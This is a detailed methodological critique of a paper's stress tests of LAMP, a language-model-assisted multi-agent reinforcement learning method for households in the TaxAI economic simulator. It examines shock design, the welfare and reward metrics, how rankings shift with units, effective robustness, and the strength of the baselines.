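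Researchers could instead draw shocks from history. The simplest way is to pick past years at random and copy all of a year's changes together, which preserves how some variables tend to move together. Another way is to estimate the variables' averages and covariances and use them to draw new combinations. Both methods work poorly for severe crises because history contains few examples. Both methods would also be hard to apply to TaxAI, since its depreciation rate stands for several things that economic statistics record separately.

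The covariances also offer a way to measure plausibility. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, d, which is given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of shocks, μ their historical averages and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.8 and a scenario moves each by two standard deviations. If both move in the same direction, the distance is 2.1. If they move in opposite directions, it is 6.3, although each movement is just as large as before. Checking parameters one at a time would miss this difference.

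### How the Federal Reserve builds a crisis

Bank supervisors have long experience of choosing shocks. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to help set their capital requirements. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks, and a severe global recession follows. Share prices fall by about 58% within three quarters, and US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027.

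The Fed's economists start with a story and use published guides to limit how far key variables, such as unemployment and house prices, can move. They then feed the rise in unemployment into a small model of the US economy, which calculates output, income, inflation and part of the path of interest rates. In earlier years, staff used their judgement to adjust the results of a similar model. The scenario specifies 28 variables for each of 13 quarters. Banks with large trading operations also face a separate market shock, and those with large trading or custody businesses face the default of their largest counterparty.

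With its June results, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a comparison of the severe scenarios for 2025 and 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Three-month Treasury rate after its fall | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield after its fall | 1.0% | 2.3% |

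Interest rates fall in both scenarios, whereas LAMP's crisis raises the rate to 10%. Either direction can be reasonable, since central banks usually cut rates when demand collapses, while in the model by Nuño and colleagues, higher production costs go with a higher natural rate. But testing a policy in one direction gives little evidence about how it would do in the other. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after a sharp rise in interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank had not yet entered the Fed's annual test, but the severe scenario for 2022 had kept short-term rates near zero, so a bank that passed it could still have been vulnerable to rising rates.

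Results from different scenarios are also hard to compare. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' combined capital fell less in the 2026 test than in any other since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. Banks may have become stronger, but the test also covered 32 banks instead of the 22 in 2025, and its scenario had a much smaller fall in output, though a larger fall in commercial property prices.

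The Fed published a draft of its 2026 scenario for public comment before settling it. FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that six trade associations called the draft overly severe and asked the Fed to use risks that banks "may plausibly face". The associations represent financial firms, which have an interest in lower capital requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to invite comments on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years.

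Publishing scenarios in advance lets outsiders find mistakes, but American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* says it also raises concerns about predictability and incentives. A bank could prepare for the announced recession and neglect others. LAMP's regimes have the same problem, because their nine numbers are now public and researchers can adjust a new method until it does well on those numbers. The comparison would be fairer if researchers drew new settings after all the methods had finished training.

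### Searching for the smallest shock that causes failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for the smallest shock that produces it. Suppose failure means a 20% fall in consumption for the household that lives on its wages. With the consumption tax unchanged, this happens in the long run when the rental rate rises from 0.10 to about 0.156. Any increases in depreciation and the interest rate that add up to 5.6 percentage points are enough.

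Which of these combinations is smallest depends on what counts as a large change in each variable. Suppose, for illustration, that depreciation and the interest rate vary independently, with standard deviations of one and two percentage points respectively. The smallest shock that makes the household fail then adds about 1.1 points to depreciation and 4.5 to the interest rate, which is 2.5 standard deviations from normal. LAMP's crisis adds 4 and 6 points, which is 5 standard deviations from normal, so on these assumptions the household would fail at a shock half as far from normal as LAMP's crisis.

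There is no such formula for a learned policy, so researchers have to search for its breaking point with the simulator. They can choose a direction, such as the path from the stable regime to the crisis, and test its midpoint. If the policy survives, they repeat the test in the more severe half, and otherwise in the milder half. Ten such steps narrow the breaking point to about a thousandth of the original range, provided that a policy that fails at one severity also fails at all higher ones. Each step needs several random seeds, because a policy may survive a shock in one run and fail in another.

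This kind of search can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. For example, LAMP might be most vulnerable to low wages and MADDPG to high interest rates, in which case a single crisis regime could favour either method by accident. But a search also finds weaknesses in the simulator. The smallest shock that ends a run might only trigger one of TaxAI's termination rules, such as its inequality limit, so researchers would have to examine the failed runs before blaming the policy.

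### Training in more than one regime

The tests so far change the conditions in which a trained policy runs, but researchers can also change the conditions in which it trains. LAMP's three regimes allow nine combinations of training and testing, and Ma and colleagues report the three with training in the stable regime. Training and testing policies in the crisis would show what is achievable there. Training them in the crisis and testing them in the stable regime would show whether learning to survive a crisis makes households too cautious when the economy is stable.

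Chen, Cont and colleagues trained a simulated household separately in four policy regimes (*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Bank of England working paper, 2025). Each regime combined a strong or weak central bank response to inflation with a strong or weak tax response to government debt. The household knew its own preferences but not how the economy worked. In all four regimes, it learned the solution that economists derive mathematically. Households that learn by a more traditional method, updating forecasts with simple statistics, can reach only two of these solutions.

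The networks stayed fixed during tests, whereas Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether LAMP's did. But Chen and colleagues tested each household only in the regime where it had trained, so the results show that a household can learn each regime, but not how it would perform after a change of regime. They state that they did not test generalization. Doing so would take twelve more combinations, pairing the household trained in each regime, with its network fixed, with each of the other three regimes.

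Learning was also fragile. The researchers held the household's choices in place once they came within 0.01% of the known solution. Without this rule, the household found the solution after about 750,000 steps and then drifted away. Most results come from a single seed, and when the researchers tried ten seeds in one regime, some households took much longer to learn. Nobody knows the best policy in TaxAI in advance, so the 0.01% rule could not be used there. A policy trained in the crisis regime might itself be poor, which could make LAMP look better adapted than it is by comparison.

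Training a policy for every setting used to be slow. Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026) trained households 75 to 724 times faster with *JaxMARL-BC*, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, than with the original version of the same economic model. They completed 110 training runs (eleven settings with ten seeds each) in about two hours, and estimate that this would previously have taken more than a month. At the same speed, training ten policies in each of the eight factorial settings would take about an hour and a half, and a grid of 125 settings with eight seeds each would take about 18 hours.

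The 110 runs varied how much households differ in the return they earn on capital, to find a value that produces realistic inequality. They did not test crises. During training, the economy already switched between a good state with 4% unemployment and a bad one with 10%, and households could observe which state it was in. An out-of-distribution test of a policy trained in this simulator would therefore need a deeper or longer downturn than those in training. The simulator's speed would also help little with LAMP, whose language model takes far longer to run than the simulator. Large grids of settings are more practical for purely numerical policies such as MADDPG, and researchers could use those results to choose a few informative settings for LAMP.

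## What the reward, welfare and survival figures measure

However researchers choose the shocks, they need a score to compare the policies afterwards. Ma and colleagues judge each method by its average reward, its social welfare and the number of years the economy lasts. They also report total consumption and labour, but only to describe how households behave. These are the average reward and welfare of all eight methods:

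| Method | Reward, stable | Reward, slowdown | Reward, crisis | Welfare, stable | Welfare, slowdown | Welfare, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 8.52 | 8.21 | 8.18 | 2,560 | 2,100 | 2,330 |
| Rule-based | 7.60 | 7.39 | 7.36 | 2,280 | 1,880 | 2,090 |
| Random | 6.53 | 6.17 | 6.24 | 1,960 | 1,570 | 1,770 |
| MADDPG | 5.21 | 5.07 | 5.19 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 1,130 |
| LLM-only | 6.35 | 5.94 | 6.03 | 1,900 | 1,780 | 1,810 |
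| CoT | 6.75 | 6.33 | 6.46 | 2,030 | 1,900 | 1,940 |
| ReAct | 7.44 | 6.95 | 7.05 | 2,230 | 2,080 | 2,110 |
| Reflexion | 6.59 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 1,980 | 1,060 | 1,100 |

LAMP ranks first in all six columns. But a welfare of 2,100 can come from many mediocre years or fewer, better ones, and a reward of 8.52 has no obvious meaning in money or living standards.

Average reward is a household's utility for one year, averaged over households and years. If LAMP kept TaxAI's log utility, as its results suggest, this is the average of ln c − h³/3. Ma and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all households' utilities over the whole run, but their published figures look like the total for an average household. Ten households with a yearly utility of 8.52 each would accumulate about 25,600 in 300 years, ten times the welfare in the table.

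Welfare also weights every year equally, while households in training discount each later year by a further 2.5%. If a run ends after 150 years instead of 300, social welfare falls by half, but a household's discounted return, measured from the start of the run, falls by only about 2%. A household therefore has little reason to give up consumption today to prevent a collapse a century away, even though that collapse would greatly reduce the welfare score.

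### Welfare is roughly reward times years

In a single run, a household's total utility equals its average yearly utility multiplied by the number of years. The same should hold approximately for averages over several runs. Ma and colleagues' ablation, an experiment in which they removed one part of LAMP at a time, makes it possible to check this because it includes survival years:

| Version of LAMP, stable regime | Reward | Years | Reward × years | Reported welfare |
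|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.52 | 300 | 2,556 | 2,560 |
| Without Speak | 8.42 | 300 | 2,526 | 2,530 |
| Without experience pool | 8.45 | 150 | 1,268 | 1,250 |
| Without long-term reasoning | 5.31 | 219 | 1,163 | 1,150 |
| Without short-term reasoning | 8.18 | 208 | 1,701 | 1,670 |
| News at random times | 8.52 | 141 | 1,201 | 1,190 |

Average reward multiplied by the number of years the economy survived is within 2% of the reported welfare in every row of the table. When news arrived at random times, LAMP earned the same average reward as the complete version, but its economy lasted less than half as long and welfare fell by 53%. Ma and colleagues write that random timing keeps welfare "similar", but that is true only of the reward. Average reward covers only the years before a collapse, so a method can score well on it even if its economy keeps collapsing.

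A higher welfare total can reflect longer runs rather than better-off households. In TaxAI's benchmark with a government that maximised welfare, Mi and colleagues reported welfare of 1,345 for MADDPG and 1,945 for HATRPO, another learning method. MADDPG's runs lasted 204 years and HATRPO's lasted 300, so welfare per year was about 6.6 and 6.5 respectively. HATRPO's higher total came entirely from the extra years.

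### How long the runs lasted in the slowdown and the crisis

Ma and colleagues report no survival years for the slowdown and the crisis, but dividing welfare by reward gives an estimate:

| Method | Stable | Slowdown | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 300 | 256 | 285 |
| Rule-based | 300 | 254 | 284 |
| Random | 300 | 254 | 284 |
| MADDPG | 225 | 231 | 218 |
| LLM-only | 299 | 300 | 300 |
| CoT | 301 | 300 | 300 |
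| ReAct | 300 | 299 | 299 |
| Reflexion | 300 | 299 | 299 |

These estimates are slightly imprecise. Rounding in the published figures explains the estimate of 301 years, which is above the maximum of 300, and the same division gives one to four years too few for the four ablated versions whose runs ended early. These errors are too small to hide the differences between methods. LAMP, the rule-based method and random choice all last about 255 years in the slowdown and 284 in the crisis, while the four methods that only prompt a language model last the full 300.

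MADDPG's runs ended early even in the regime it trained in. Its welfare in the stable regime was 1,170, but would have been about 1,560 if every run had lasted 300 years, as Ma and colleagues state in one version of the paper. In one version of the appendix, they also say they gave MADDPG more training partly to stop the economy from collapsing after a single step.

The match between LAMP, the rule-based method and random choice is more striking when their standard deviations are compared. In the slowdown, LAMP's welfare has a standard deviation of 693, a third of its average, while its reward varies by only 0.12, so almost all of the variation in welfare must come from the length of the runs. Dividing the standard deviation of welfare by the average reward gives a spread in run length of about 84 years for LAMP, 82 for the rule-based method and 84 for random choice. In the crisis, the spreads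 are about 39, 34 and 34 years. If the averages cover eight runs, each method lost roughly 350 years in total in the slowdown. A single run can lose at most 299 years, so at least two of each method's eight runs ended early.

In the slowdown, the rule-based households consumed more than twice as much as the random ones and worked 65% more than LAMP's. It would be odd for households this different to cause collapses on the same schedule. There are several possible explanations, and which one is right can't be determined from the published results.

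The methods may have shared random seeds, so that the same unlucky draws ended the same runs whatever the households did. The changed parameters must also have contributed, because none of these runs seems to have ended early in the stable regime. If the prompt-only methods used the same seeds, their runs survived the draws that ended the others.

Government policy could also explain the results, since taxes affect inequality and government spending counts towards the limit on total consumption. Ma and colleagues do not specify which government policy each baseline faced. If LAMP, the rule-based method and random choice shared one trained government while the prompt-only methods had another, that difference could explain both groups' results. Government policy can have a large effect. In TaxAI's benchmark, households acting at random without taxes lasted one year, whereas LAMP's random households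 lasted 300 years in the stable regime, although the benchmark also had more households.

The prompt-only methods may also have been evaluated differently. In every regime, the standard deviation of their welfare is close to 300 times that of their reward, as one would expect if every run had the same length. With eight seeds, that would mean 96 runs, none of which ended early. The economies may have survived every run, the researchers may have switched off the rules that end a run, or they may have multiplied each average reward by 300. The published averages would look the same in each case.

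Finally, the prompt-only households may have kept their economies from collapsing by working more. Their labour totals in the slowdown are between 0.96 and 1.15 million, compared with 0.37 million for LAMP and 0.62 million for the rule-based method. More work produces more output, so consumption and government spending are less likely to exceed it. But MADDPG's economies collapsed sooner than the rule-based ones, even though their households worked more.

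How to read LAMP's welfare depends on why its runs ended early. If they had lasted as long as ReAct's in the slowdown, with the same yearly reward, LAMP's welfare would have been about 2,460 instead of 2,100. The higher figure would be fairer if the early endings had nothing to do with the households, but if LAMP's households caused them, the lower figure reflects a real weakness. Readers could tell which is true from a list of when each run ended and under which rule.

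### Why percentage gains in utility mean little

Ma and colleagues report that LAMP's average reward in the stable regime is 14.5% higher than that of ReAct, the best prompt-only method (8.52 versus 7.44). But the percentage depends on the unit in which the simulator measures consumption.

Suppose it measured consumption in units 1,000 times larger, as if it counted thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Every household would consume exactly what it did before, but the number c would be 1,000 times smaller. Since

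ln(c/1000) = ln c − 6.91,

every yearly utility would fall by 6.91. LAMP's reward would become 1.61 and ReAct's 0.53, and LAMP's lead would grow from 14.5% to about 203%. The same problem arises with temperatures, where 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C because the zero point is a convention.

In the larger unit, MADDPG's reward becomes negative, so the 63.5% gain over MADDPG in the paper's abstract has no meaning. The 63.5% is the difference in average reward, although the abstract calls it a gain in "cumulative return". Welfare, which accumulates over the run, was 118.8% higher than under MADDPG.

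A change of unit shifts utility by the same amount in every year, so researchers can compare methods by subtracting their average rewards. The difference between LAMP and ReAct, for example, is 1.08 in either unit. Welfare can be compared this way only if the runs are equally long, because the change of unit shifts welfare more in a longer run.

In the slowdown, changing the unit of consumption can reverse the ranking of LAMP and ReAct. LAMP's welfare is 2,100 and ReAct's is 2,080. Measuring consumption in units a tenth as large, like dimes instead of dollars, adds 2.30 to utility each year. LAMP gains this amount for 256 years, which raises its welfare to about 2,690. ReAct gains it for 299 years, which raises its welfare to about 2,770. ReAct then ranks higher, although consumption and work are unchanged in both economies.

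The reversal happens because the years after a collapse count as zero welfare. With log utility, a household that consumes exactly one unit and does no work has a utility of zero, so the choice of unit determines whether another year of life counts as a gain or a loss. The same problem can arise with published figures. In a test of TaxAI with a government that maximised growth, Mi and colleagues found an average yearly utility of −22.7 under MADDPG. Three hundred such years add up to about −6,800, while an economy that collapsed after one such year would score −22.7 and rank far higher.

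Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting reward and survival years separately. Alternatively, they could choose a consumption level that represents life after a collapse and count the missing years at that level. This requires judging how bad a collapse is, but the choice of unit in the current welfare score already implies such a judgement.

### What a lead is worth in consumption

Economists usually translate a difference in utility into a consumption-equivalent gain, the percentage by which a household's consumption would have to rise every year to give the same gain in utility. With log utility, raising consumption by a share g adds ln(1 + g) each year. A lead of Δ is therefore worth

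g = e^Δ − 1.

For LAMP's lead of 1.08 over ReAct, g is 1.94, or 194%. ReAct's households would need almost three times their consumption, without working more, to be as well off on average as LAMP's. For LAMP's lead of 0.92 over the rule-based method, g is 151%. MADDPG's households, which are 3.31 behind LAMP's, would need about 27 times their consumption to match them. Unlike the 14.5%, these figures don't depend on the units used.

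In the stable regime, LAMP earns a higher reward than ReAct even though its households consume 63% less. They also consume less than the households of every other method except random choice. Ma and colleagues write in their figure captions that LAMP has higher consumption than the baselines, but their own numbers contradict this. For the amount consumed to explain the whole difference in reward, LAMP's households would have to consume nearly three times as much as ReAct's. LAMP's lead must therefore come from less work, a more even spread of consumption, or both.

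The size of this other advantage follows from the totals. On total consumption alone, ReAct's reward should be ln(621/230), or 0.99, higher than LAMP's. It is 1.08 lower, so work and uneven consumption must cost ReAct's households 2.07 more than LAMP's. The last column gives the same calculation for other methods:

| Method, stable regime | Consumption | Labour | Extra utility lost to work and unevenness, compared with LAMP |
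|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 230,000 | 313,000 | 0 |
| Rule-based | 319,000 | 568,000 | 1.25 |
| Random | 145,000 | 484,000 | 1.53 |
| ReAct | 621,000 | 1,020,000 | 2.07 |
| MADDPG | 532,000 | 782,000 | 4.15 |

The calculation treats the consumption figures as yearly. They cannot be totals for a whole run in the units used in the utility function, because a reward of 8.52 requires average consumption of at least e^8.52, or about 5,000 per household per year. Ten households would then consume at least 15 million over 300 years.

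The cost of work alone could explain LAMP's lead of 2.07 over ReAct, but ReAct's households would have to be overworking badly. Suppose that everyone in an economy works the same hours and that the labour totals are proportional to hours. ReAct's households then work 3.3 times as long as LAMP's, and their cost of work is about 35 times as high because it rises with the cube of hours. To account for the whole lead, ReAct's households would have to work about 1.86 in the model's units and LAMP's about 0.57, whereas a household that spends its wages as it earns them does best at 1. Such overwork is possible for a language model that never trained on the reward. The proportionality is uncertain, however, because TaxAI's measure of labour weights hours by productivity and LAMP's totals may do the same.

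TaxAI's results suggest that work can affect utility this much. In the growth-maximising test, Mi and colleagues found a yearly utility of 8.7 for the wealthiest tenth of households and −24.1 for the middle class, a gap of 32.8. The wealthy consumed 69 times as much, but under log utility that accounts for only 4.2 of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from work, since the wealthy supplied about a third as much labour.

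Uneven consumption could also explain LAMP's lead. If two households consume 50 each, their average log utility is ln 50. If one consumes 10 and the other 90, it is ln 30, so the uneven split lowers average utility as much as cutting everyone's consumption by 40%. Year-to-year variation lowers a single household's average utility in the same way. In TaxAI's growth-maximising test, the wealthiest tenth accounted for about 92% of all consumption. Compared with equal shares, that lowers average utility by about 2.1, almost exactly the gap between LAMP and ReAct that needs explaining.

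The MADDPG results are clearer evidence that unevenness affected reward for at least one method. MADDPG's reward is 2.23 lower than ReAct's, but its consumption is only 14% lower, which accounts for 0.15 of the gap. Its labour total is also lower, which should have raised its reward. If the labour totals are a fair guide to hours, most of the gap must therefore come from an uneven distribution of consumption or work.

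Ma and colleagues attribute LAMP's higher welfare to "efficiency rather than brute-force spending or overwork". The labour totals support the claim about overwork. But low consumption alone does not show efficiency, because a household that saves more than it needs also consumes little, and wealth left over at the end of a run earns no reward. Part of LAMP's lead might equally come from a more equal economy, which is different from an efficient one. Separate averages of ln c and h³/3 for each method would show how much of the lead comes from work, and the average consumption of each household would show how much comes from the way consumption is distributed.

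### What "robustness" means in the abstract

In the abstract, Ma and colleagues also report that LAMP improves "robustness" by 18.8% over learned baselines and 59.4% over prompt-only baselines. Robustness is not among the five measures they define, and neither percentage matches LAMP's lead in reward or welfare over MADDPG or the LLM-only method in the shifted regimes. Readers will naturally take the percentages to mean that LAMP copes better with bad conditions, because the paper tests policies in a slowdown and a crisis and describes the crisis regime as a test of robustness.

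The two percentages instead match differences in the standard deviation of the average reward in the stable regime, which is 0.13 for LAMP, 0.16 for MADDPG and 0.32 for the LLM-only method. LAMP's is 18.75% lower than MADDPG's and 59.375% lower than the LLM-only method's, which round to the abstract's figures. The gains in return that the abstract lists beside them, 63.5% and 34.0%, also fit LAMP's reward leads over the same two methods, apart from a small discrepancy in the second. This explanation is an inference, because Ma and colleagues don't show the calculation, but both figures are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point by chance.

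On this reading, the abstract's robustness figures measure how much results differ between runs in the economy where LAMP trained, with no slowdown or crisis involved. This spread matters because a method whose success depends on a lucky seed is less reliable, but a policy that always made the same bad choice would also count as very robust. The percentages are also less precise than they look. If 0.13 and 0.16 are rounded to two decimals, the true reduction could be from about 13% to 24%.

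The choice of reward over welfare matters too, since reward leaves out early collapses. These are the standard deviations of welfare:

| Method | Stable | Slowdown | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 38 | 693 | 316 |
| Rule-based | 100 | 609 | 253 |
| Random | 106 | 520 | 214 |
| MADDPG | 551 | 377 | 569 |
| LLM-only | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| CoT | 103 | 106 | 105 |
| ReAct | 79 | 65 | 55 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 120 | 124 |

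LAMP's welfare varies the least of any method's in the stable regime and the most in the slowdown, where its spread is more than seven times that of the LLM-only method. Ma and colleagues write in a figure caption that LAMP's welfare generally varies less than that of the prompt-only methods in each environment. This is true in the stable regime but not in the other two. The high spread comes almost entirely from runs that ended early, so it is a serious weakness of LAMP only if its households caused those runs to end.

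### Who gains and who loses

An average of log utilities gives more weight to the poor than an average of incomes does, because an extra dollar raises utility more for a household that consumes little. But one household's gain can still cancel another's loss. If a rich household's consumption doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and a poor household's halves from 20 to 10, the average reward stays the same.

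LAMP's crisis regime could produce this kind of exchange. In the earlier example, the less wealthy household's income fell from 104 to 81 and the rich household's rose from 90 to 135. Suppose each type made up half of all households, hours worked stayed the same, and each household's consumption changed in proportion to its income. Average utility would rise by about 0.08 in the crisis, although half of the households had lost more than a fifth of their income. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the crisis had not worsened the policy's results.

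The gap in utility between groups of households can be far larger than the differences between methods. In TaxAI's growth-maximising test, Mi and colleagues reported a yearly utility of −25.6 for the poorer half of households and 8.7 for the wealthiest tenth. A policy that raised the utility of the wealthiest tenth by 10 and left everyone else's unchanged would improve the average by 1, as would a policy that raised everyone's utility by 1. The two policies would rank equally in a table of average rewards.

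None of the five measures for LAMP describes inequality, although the simulator calculates the Gini coefficients of income and wealth every year as a test for ending a run. Ma and colleagues also train separate household policies for the richest 10%, the middle 40% and the poorest 50%, which would let them report a reward for each group in each regime. If the economy has only ten households, a ten-row table could show the results for each one.

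## Does the advantage survive the shift?

LAMP has the highest average reward in every regime, and Ma and colleagues write that its advantage over ReAct "remains" in the slowdown and the crisis. But a method can score highest after a shift and still lose more than its competitors or see its lead shrink. The published rewards lead to different conclusions depending on whether we compare rank, reward lost, or the size of the lead.

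### Highest score, smallest drop and growing lead

The table gives each method's drop from the stable regime and LAMP's lead over that method. These are subtractions from the published averages.

| Method | Drop, slowdown | Drop, crisis | LAMP's lead, stable | LAMP's lead, slowdown | LAMP's lead, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 0.31 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| Rule-based | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
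| Random | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 1.94 |
| MADDPG | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.31 | 3.14 | 2.99 |
| LLM-only | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.15 |
| CoT | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| ReAct | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Reflexion | 3.05 | 2.91 | 1.93 | 4.67 | 4.50 |

LAMP's drop is the third smallest in the slowdown and the sixth smallest in the crisis, where even households that choose at random lose less.

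LAMP's lead over ReAct grows after the shift, but its lead over the rule-based method, its closest competitor, shrinks. ReAct loses more than LAMP, so LAMP's lead over it widens from 1.08 to 1.26 in the slowdown and 1.13 in the crisis. The rule-based method loses less than LAMP, so that lead narrows from 0.92 to 0.82 in both regimes. Ma and colleagues emphasise ReAct because it is the strongest baseline with a language model, but the rule-based method earns more than ReAct in all three regimes. LAMP's lead over the rule-based method is still large, since the rule-based households would need 127% more consumption to make up a gap of 0.82.

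A small drop in performance can reflect a weak system rather than a stable one. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested systems that predict where road users will go. In one test, they held back the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and deleted those road users before testing. A naive predictor that saw neither the map nor the other vehicles missed the final position by 11.4 metres in familiar scenes and 12.8 metres in the altered ones, a rise of 12%. Wayformer's error rose by 21%, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. The naive predictor looks more stable in percentage terms, but its error grew more in metres and was over four times as large. Because a weak predictor may degrade little when "it had little to lose", Navarro and colleagues score quality and stability separately.

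MADDPG is LAMP's equivalent of the naive predictor. In the crisis, its reward falls by only 0.02, the smallest drop of any method, but is 1.05 lower than that of random choice.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) criticises measures of performance loss that include the part of a score a model would get by guessing. If guessing is right half the time, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79% are both losses of about a sixth, but the first model has lost its entire advantage over guessing and the second has lost only about 35% of its advantage.

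Random choice can also serve as a reference point for LAMP. Since it involves no learning, the drop in its score gives a rough idea of how much poorer the economy has become. LAMP's lead over random choice is 1.99 in the stable regime, 2.04 in the slowdown and 1.94 in the crisis. LAMP keeps nearly all of its lead, whereas ReAct's falls from 0.91 to 0.78 in the slowdown and 0.81 in the crisis. This supports the earlier suggestion that LAMP's drop comes mostly from a poorer economy. The comparison is only rough because random households work and save different amounts than LAMP households, so the same change in wages or interest affects them differently.

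### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines effective robustness as the part of a model's score after a shift that its score before the shift does not explain. In the paper's example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher after the shift, but it has lost almost three times as much accuracy, and its higher score could simply reflect its higher starting accuracy.

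To separate the two, the researchers tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on new images almost perfectly. This relationship gives a baseline β, the accuracy to expect after the shift from a model with a given accuracy before it. Effective robustness is the difference

ρ = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift).

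Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, which compares a model's accuracy after the shift with that of the same model without the new technique. They wanted a technique to improve both relative and effective robustness, since one that made a model worse on every test could still raise its effective robustness. Most techniques designed to make models robust did not raise effective robustness on natural changes in images, but training on larger and more varied data sometimes did.

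The same calculation works for LAMP, though with far fewer methods. A straight line fitted to six baselines, leaving out Reflexion because of its extreme fall, predicts that a method with LAMP's stable reward of 8.52 would earn 8.05 in both the slowdown and the crisis. LAMP earns 8.21 in the slowdown and 8.18 in the crisis, so its effective robustness is about 0.16 and 0.13.

These figures are positive, but they are weak evidence. The standard error of the line's prediction is about 0.19 in the slowdown and 0.14 in the crisis, and the line has to extend well past the best baseline's reward of 7.60 to reach LAMP. Adding Reflexion triples the slowdown figure to 0.48 and makes the prediction much less certain. There is also no strong reason to expect random choice, an economic rule and a prompted language model to fall on one line.

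Researchers now interpret the line more cautiously, even for image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found it across many models and types of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, but found it weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse it, so that models that are more accurate before the shift are less accurate after it.

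The line can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that the line can result from averaging over very different test cases. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the models that diagnosed chest X-rays best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to the choice of tests, many of which leave out the shifts that would hurt a model relying on misleading shortcuts. Effective robustness still usefully corrects for a head start, but a model on or above the line may fail in cases that the test averages away or never includes. LAMP's average reward could hide the same problem if its lead in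 the crisis came from rich households.

In reinforcement learning, the type of shift matters too. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the starting situation, in what an agent observes, in how its choices are carried out, in how the world responds, and in the reward. The ranking of methods depended on the type of shift in published benchmarks and in the paper's own experiments, which tested three learning methods in a simple grid world.

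For households, LAMP's regimes change the interest and depreciation rates, which affect how the world responds to a choice, and the consumption tax, which affects how much reward the choice brings. The starting situation and the observations stay the same. The results therefore give no evidence about a recession in which official statistics arrive late or the news is wrong. Such a recession could be particularly damaging for a method that depends on news.

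### How strong are the baselines?

LAMP has a large lead of 3.31 over MADDPG, the same learning method without text, but MADDPG's training seems to have mostly failed. Its households earn less than random ones in every regime, by 1.32 in the stable regime. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because MADDPG trained for 200 epochs and the other methods for 80.

MADDPG had already done badly in TaxAI. In the benchmark that Mi and colleagues ran with a welfare-maximising government, it came sixth of seven learning methods:

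| Method | Welfare | Years | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 1,345 | 204 | 6.6 |
| MAPPO | 3,335 | 275 | 12.1 |
| BMFAC | 3,722 | 293 | 12.7 |

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) limits how far each round of training can change a policy. BMFAC simplifies learning in large populations by having each household respond to group averages instead of to every other household. Both produced almost twice as much welfare per year as MADDPG, and the simulated economies lasted longer under them.

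In their appendix, Ma and colleagues replaced MADDPG with MAPPO. LAMP then earned an average reward of 8.67 in the stable regime, and plain MAPPO, which uses no language, earned 8.61. The benefit of language fell from 3.31 with MADDPG to 0.06 with MAPPO, and a gain of 0.06 is equivalent to about 6% more consumption. Plain MAPPO also scored higher than the main version of LAMP, which earned 8.52. If the statement about 80 epochs covers MAPPO, plain MAPPO reached its score with less than half of MADDPG's training.

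Ma and colleagues conclude that LAMP's gains "are not tied to a particular MARL backbone", meaning the underlying learning method. In their results, however, the size of the gains appears to depend on that method. LAMP's reward also varied with the language model, from 8.35 with Qwen3-32B to 8.65 with Gemini-2.5, a difference five times as large as the change from adding language to MAPPO.

The ablation offers a possible explanation. When Ma and colleagues removed long-term reasoning from LAMP, its reward fell to 5.31, almost the same as plain MADDPG's 5.21. The long-term text may have kept MADDPG from settling on a bad policy, a problem MAPPO did not have. Stabilising MADDPG's training is useful, but it is different from helping households understand a crisis.

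Image recognition went through a similar correction. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for new conditions with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. When carefully implemented, ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods across seven datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the lesson of that work was that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing rather than better algorithms.

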